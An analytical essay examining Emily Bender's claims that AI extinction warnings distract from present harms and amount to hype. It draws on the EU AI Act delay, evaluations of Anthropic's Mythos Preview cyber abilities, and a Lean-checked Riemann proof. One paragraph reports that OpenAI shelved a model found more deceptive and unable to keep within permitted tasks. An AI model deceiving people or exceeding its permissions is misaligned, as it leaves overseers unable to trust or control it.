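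So funders had not abandoned the field. Grunewald cautions that grants take months to arrange and that opinion may take even longer to reach the people who award them. His figures are also amounts, not shares, and an amount can rise by less than it otherwise would have, as in the imaginary parliament. The figures therefore rule out little more than a sudden collapse in funding.

### Four decisions by governments

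President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, seven months after the letter. It dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and legislative attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". The extinction warnings clearly did not stop Biden from addressing discrimination, though nobody knows what the order would have contained without them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

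The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park days after Biden signed the order, fits Bender's claim best. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables on risk were on topics related to existential risk, and the other combined democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. He accepts this as some evidence that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. The organisers said they did not mean to belittle bias or misinformation, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better.

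Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to a climate summit, which naturally focuses on global warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison is weak because the same few companies sell the same chatbots and image generators worldwide, so bias in these products is a global problem too. Present harms got less time at Bletchley Park, most likely because of talk of existential risk. It is harder to say what effect this had beyond the use of two days of ministers' time, since a summit passes no laws.

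California, by contrast, acted on present harms rather than catastrophic risk. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other faked content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he was concerned that the vetoed bill would burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, and he argued that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Legislators could have spent the time they gave the failed bill on something else, but concern for industry helped to defeat it, and the bills on present harms still became law.

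The largest setback for efforts to address present harms came in the European Union. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many of the uses Bender complains about. According to the National Law Review, the duties cover AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

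Some of the harm may outlast the delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act delays let high-risk systems dodge oversight* that the timetable gives companies a reason to rush out their riskiest products first.

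The official reasons for the delay are late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and the prospect of higher costs for companies. Existential risk is not among them. Governments and companies also applied pressure. Denmark and Germany both pushed for a one-year extension, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's driving the EU's AI Act shakeup*. Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* reports that the Trump administration attacked the Act as discrimination against American firms and that 46 chief executives sent a letter. It also cites campaigners' estimate that technology companies had spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. When the European Commission proposed the delay that November, Reuters' headline attributed it to "Big Tech pushback". The standards really were late, so lobbying may not have been decisive, but together these causes explain the delay without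 concern about extinction playing a part.

The same regulation strengthened some protections. It bans "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Another change lets more companies and public bodies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. European legislators could evidently still act on present harms, at least where no powerful industry wanted to defend the product.

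A defender of the distraction claim could reply that extinction talk did its damage indirectly. *Nature*'s editors argued that it feeds a race between nations, and a government that believes AI is immensely powerful may loosen its rules for fear of falling behind. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how Europe's leaders talked more about competitiveness as they weakened the Act. But to blame the warnings, a defender would have to show that officials came to believe in AI's power because of people who feared it, and not because of ChatGPT's success or the companies selling AI.

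## Are warnings about powerful AI hype?

If officials have come to believe that AI is powerful, it matters whether they are right as well as who persuaded them. Bender thinks they are wrong, and "hype" is her word for what misled them. But people who call a warning hype can mean any of three things:

- AI systems can't do what the warning says they can
- AI systems have no minds, so they understand nothing and want nothing
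- companies put out warnings because frightening stories help to sell the product

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a calculator has no mind but does arithmetic better than any person, and an advertisement can be accurate.

### Bender's position since 2023

Bender has usually made all three claims together. In August 2023 she and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. They argued that language models "have no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a stock phrase. They said extinction warnings were a "maneuver" that pointed regulators towards imaginary dangers.

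Bender and Hanna used "let alone" to go from saying that a system has no mind to saying that it lacks an ability, but they gave no argument for that step. Their point about evidence was stronger. OpenAI claimed that its systems could solve problems that weren't in their training data, but it wouldn't describe the data, so nobody outside the company could check.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna define hype as inflating something that "you, the consumer, absolutely need to buy or invest in" early. They argue that warnings are also hype, because talk of doom makes a technology's creators look powerful, "if not godlike". Their example is a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their *p(doom)*, the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%.

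Answers that far apart suggest that nobody in the room was measuring anything, but they are a reason to be unsure rather than to settle on zero. The book goes further than uncertainty. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes its verdict that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or "even nonexistent".

In January 2026, Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie published a narrower essay in Tech Policy Press, arguing against language that makes software sound human. They later turned the argument into advice in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), which recommends that writers describe a system by what people build it or use it to do, present people as the ones acting, and avoid grand metaphors about thinking. This is good advice, but anyone can follow it and still be frightened.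 For example, the sentence "Criminals used this software to break into a hospital's network" meets all of its requirements.

Bender also objects to the name "AI". In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that putting protein folding, chess and text generation under one label is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests that a single technology does them all. A month later, in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she granted that protein-folding models had proved useful to biologists. She wanted anyone who calls a product AI to show that it isn't "slop". Asking for evidence about each product is more reasonable than generally denying that AI can do much.

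In the spring, Bender again rejected such warnings in general. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies' alarms about their own products are "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Bender's own list of press appearances dates the BBC article to 29 April. Three weeks earlier, one company had made a claim of this kind that outsiders could partly check.

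### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, describing a "leap" in its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic did not release the model generally. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

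Many people were unconvinced. The security researcher Bruce Schneier said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* that many smaller models were just as capable. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had publicised the warning in a video, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that they had been at 50/50.

The most thorough review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate skills. An attacker has to find a flaw, such as a line of code that lets a program overwrite its own memory, and then exploit it by working out exactly what input will make the program crash or run the attacker's commands.

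The evidence supports Anthropic on exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called its equal, was two or three months ahead. Some of those sceptics had looked at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others had relied on tests too easy to separate the two models. Mythos Preview also completed one simulated network attack, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, in 3 out of 10 attempts, while no other model completed it.

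Seven months isn't very long, though. If the trend held, an ordinary new model would have been as good by about November.

Finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also given defenders a great deal of money to spend on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. AISLE, a startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had shown off. (Recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is the easier job.)

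Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used code library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the maintainers already had. Sceptics can make too much of this case, because experts and several AI scanners had already checked curl thoroughly and may have left little for any tool to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which save human experts a lot of time.

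Another limit of the tests is that the AI Security Institute's simulated targets were poorly defended. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", but the institute's researchers couldn't tell whether Mythos could do meaningful damage to a well-defended system, as Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

Anthropic was right about the leap in exploiting flaws, but it had given much less evidence of a leap in finding them, so only the second claim can fairly be called "unsubstantiated".

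Bender doesn't seem to have examined the Mythos case herself. She names no model in her remark to the BBC, as the Tech Policy Lab quotes it, and no headline from that spring in the archive of her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, mentions Mythos. The September reading list by Bender and colleagues does recommend a Channel 4 interview with Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute about the "purposely vague language" around Mythos. Khlaaf had a point about vagueness, since Anthropic had announced one leap in "these cyber skills" and Epoch AI had to split the claim in two before testing it.

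### Ability without a mind

A proof is much harder for critics to dispute than a benchmark result, because they can always argue that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

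In her February lecture, Bender told her audience to ask how the makers of any AI product had validated it and who benefits if people assume its output is accurate. Anthropic benefited greatly from the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, having made its stock market debut the day before. But nobody had to trust Anthropic that the proof was correct, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day.

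This is hard to reconcile with what Bender told TIME in 2023, that machine-learning systems can't pick up anything missing from their training data and that anyone who thinks they can is "expecting magic". No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. A defender could reply that the data contained the axioms and many theorems, from which every proof follows. That's true, but if the limit allows for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it allows for practically any discovery in mathematics.

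The proof doesn't affect Bender's claim about minds. Her case for that claim goes back to a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, in which they imagined an intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people's messages through an undersea cable. It learns the patterns in the messages but never sees what they are about, so it doesn't learn what they mean. Bender still held that view in *Anthropic Imagines a Very Special Boy* (2026), a live episode of her podcast with Hanna, where she said that all the models have is "which bits of words are next to which other bits of words".

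She may be right. Lean checks a proof by applying formal rules to symbols, without understanding what a prime number is, so passing its check can't show that whatever produced the proof understood it either. But then the octopus thought experiment is very little evidence about what a system can do. Software can do a lot by manipulating form alone, and if a hacker steals a company's customer data, the loss is the same whether or not the hacker's software understood anything. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, called the question of whether Mythos was AGI a red herring, because AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm.

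Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on Bender's side whose work is on her September reading list, says in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for *agentic* systems, which carry out tasks in many steps. He prefers to call them "stochastic flocks".

### Warnings as advertising

The claim that these warnings are advertising is popular well beyond Bender's circle. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (2026), a report on a talk Bender gave that April, Horgan compares AI executives to mobsters who promise protection from a threat they create. The comparison doesn't fit Bender's view, because a protection racket needs a real threat and she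 doesn't believe this one is real.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) has better evidence. It discusses system cards, in which companies describe a new model's training and failures. These resemble the list of side effects in a drug advertisement, but companies publish them voluntarily. The card for GPT-4 includes the CAPTCHA story that the Future of Life Institute repeated in 2023, but leaves out the prompts and other help that people gave the model. OpenAI made GPT-4 sound scarier than it was, and people with nothing to sell repeated the story.

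This is a reason to check companies' claims, not to assume they are false. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the EA Forum, recommends reading model releases as advertising to customers and investors, but adds that not everything in them is false. The Mythos release fits that description well.

Motives are harder to establish. Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but say "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". That may be right, but then the claim is about the effect of warnings, not anyone's honesty. The best evidence of honesty is what companies give up, because we would expect a firm that warns purely for publicity to keep selling while it warns.

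In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it had permission to do. That is bad publicity for software that companies want customers to trust with their email. Shelving the model was not an enormous sacrifice, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Bender could also reply, correctly, that OpenAI had merely declined to ship a faulty product, but the fault was of the kind that safety researchers had been warning about.

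Anthropic's record is more awkward. In April it held back Mythos Preview, which must have cost it sales. But on 9 June, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge, as reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

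A company would behave like this whether it warned only to impress investors or sincerely believed somebody was going to build the technology and wanted to build it before less careful people did. We can't tell which from its conduct, but that conduct gives outsiders good reason not to rely on its promises.

The statement is a problem for the theory that warnings about powerful AI are advertisements. Its signatories, who included Max Tegmark, whose institute wrote the pause letter, take the danger seriously. They attacked Anthropic for adding to that danger when the company was about to sell shares, which would be a strange way to promote it. Two days earlier, Bender and Hanna had attacked Anthropic for exaggerating the danger, in an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 called *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026). The episode discusses "When AI Builds Itself", Anthropic's essay on self-improvement,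 and its notes complain of "'AI safety' grifters".

### Concerns that don't depend on weak AI

Bender's argument is weakest where it depends on AI systems being incapable, but much of it doesn't. The environmental objection, for example, applies either way, because data centres use as much electricity and water to produce a correct proof as a page of nonsense.

Other harms change as the systems improve. *The AI Con* describes the arrest of Robert Williams in front of his young daughters, after Detroit police trusted a false match from facial recognition software. Better software would lead to fewer arrests like his, but it would also make it easier for the police to follow everybody else. The harm to workers changes too. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender spoke about people who lose their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job". If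 the boss is wrong, customers suffer along with the worker. A machine that can do the job spares the customers, but the worker is still unemployed, and other bosses will replace their workers too.

Bender also usefully distinguishes responsibility from accountability. When an Anthropic employee said in an interview that a company is responsible for what it puts out, Bender remarked that the employee had said "responsible, not accountable". A company can feel responsible even if nobody has the power to punish it, and this lack of accountability matters more if its product can break into computer networks.

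The concern about concentrated power gains the most force. In the KIRO 7 interview, on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Bender worried that the flood of money into AI could buy influence over officials. She expected companies to use that influence to steer regulators towards hypothetical dangers, but they could just as well use it to loosen rules on real ones. Capable products would also give the companies power without lobbying. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, the best tool then available for exploiting software flaws, and so decided who got a head start on repairing them.
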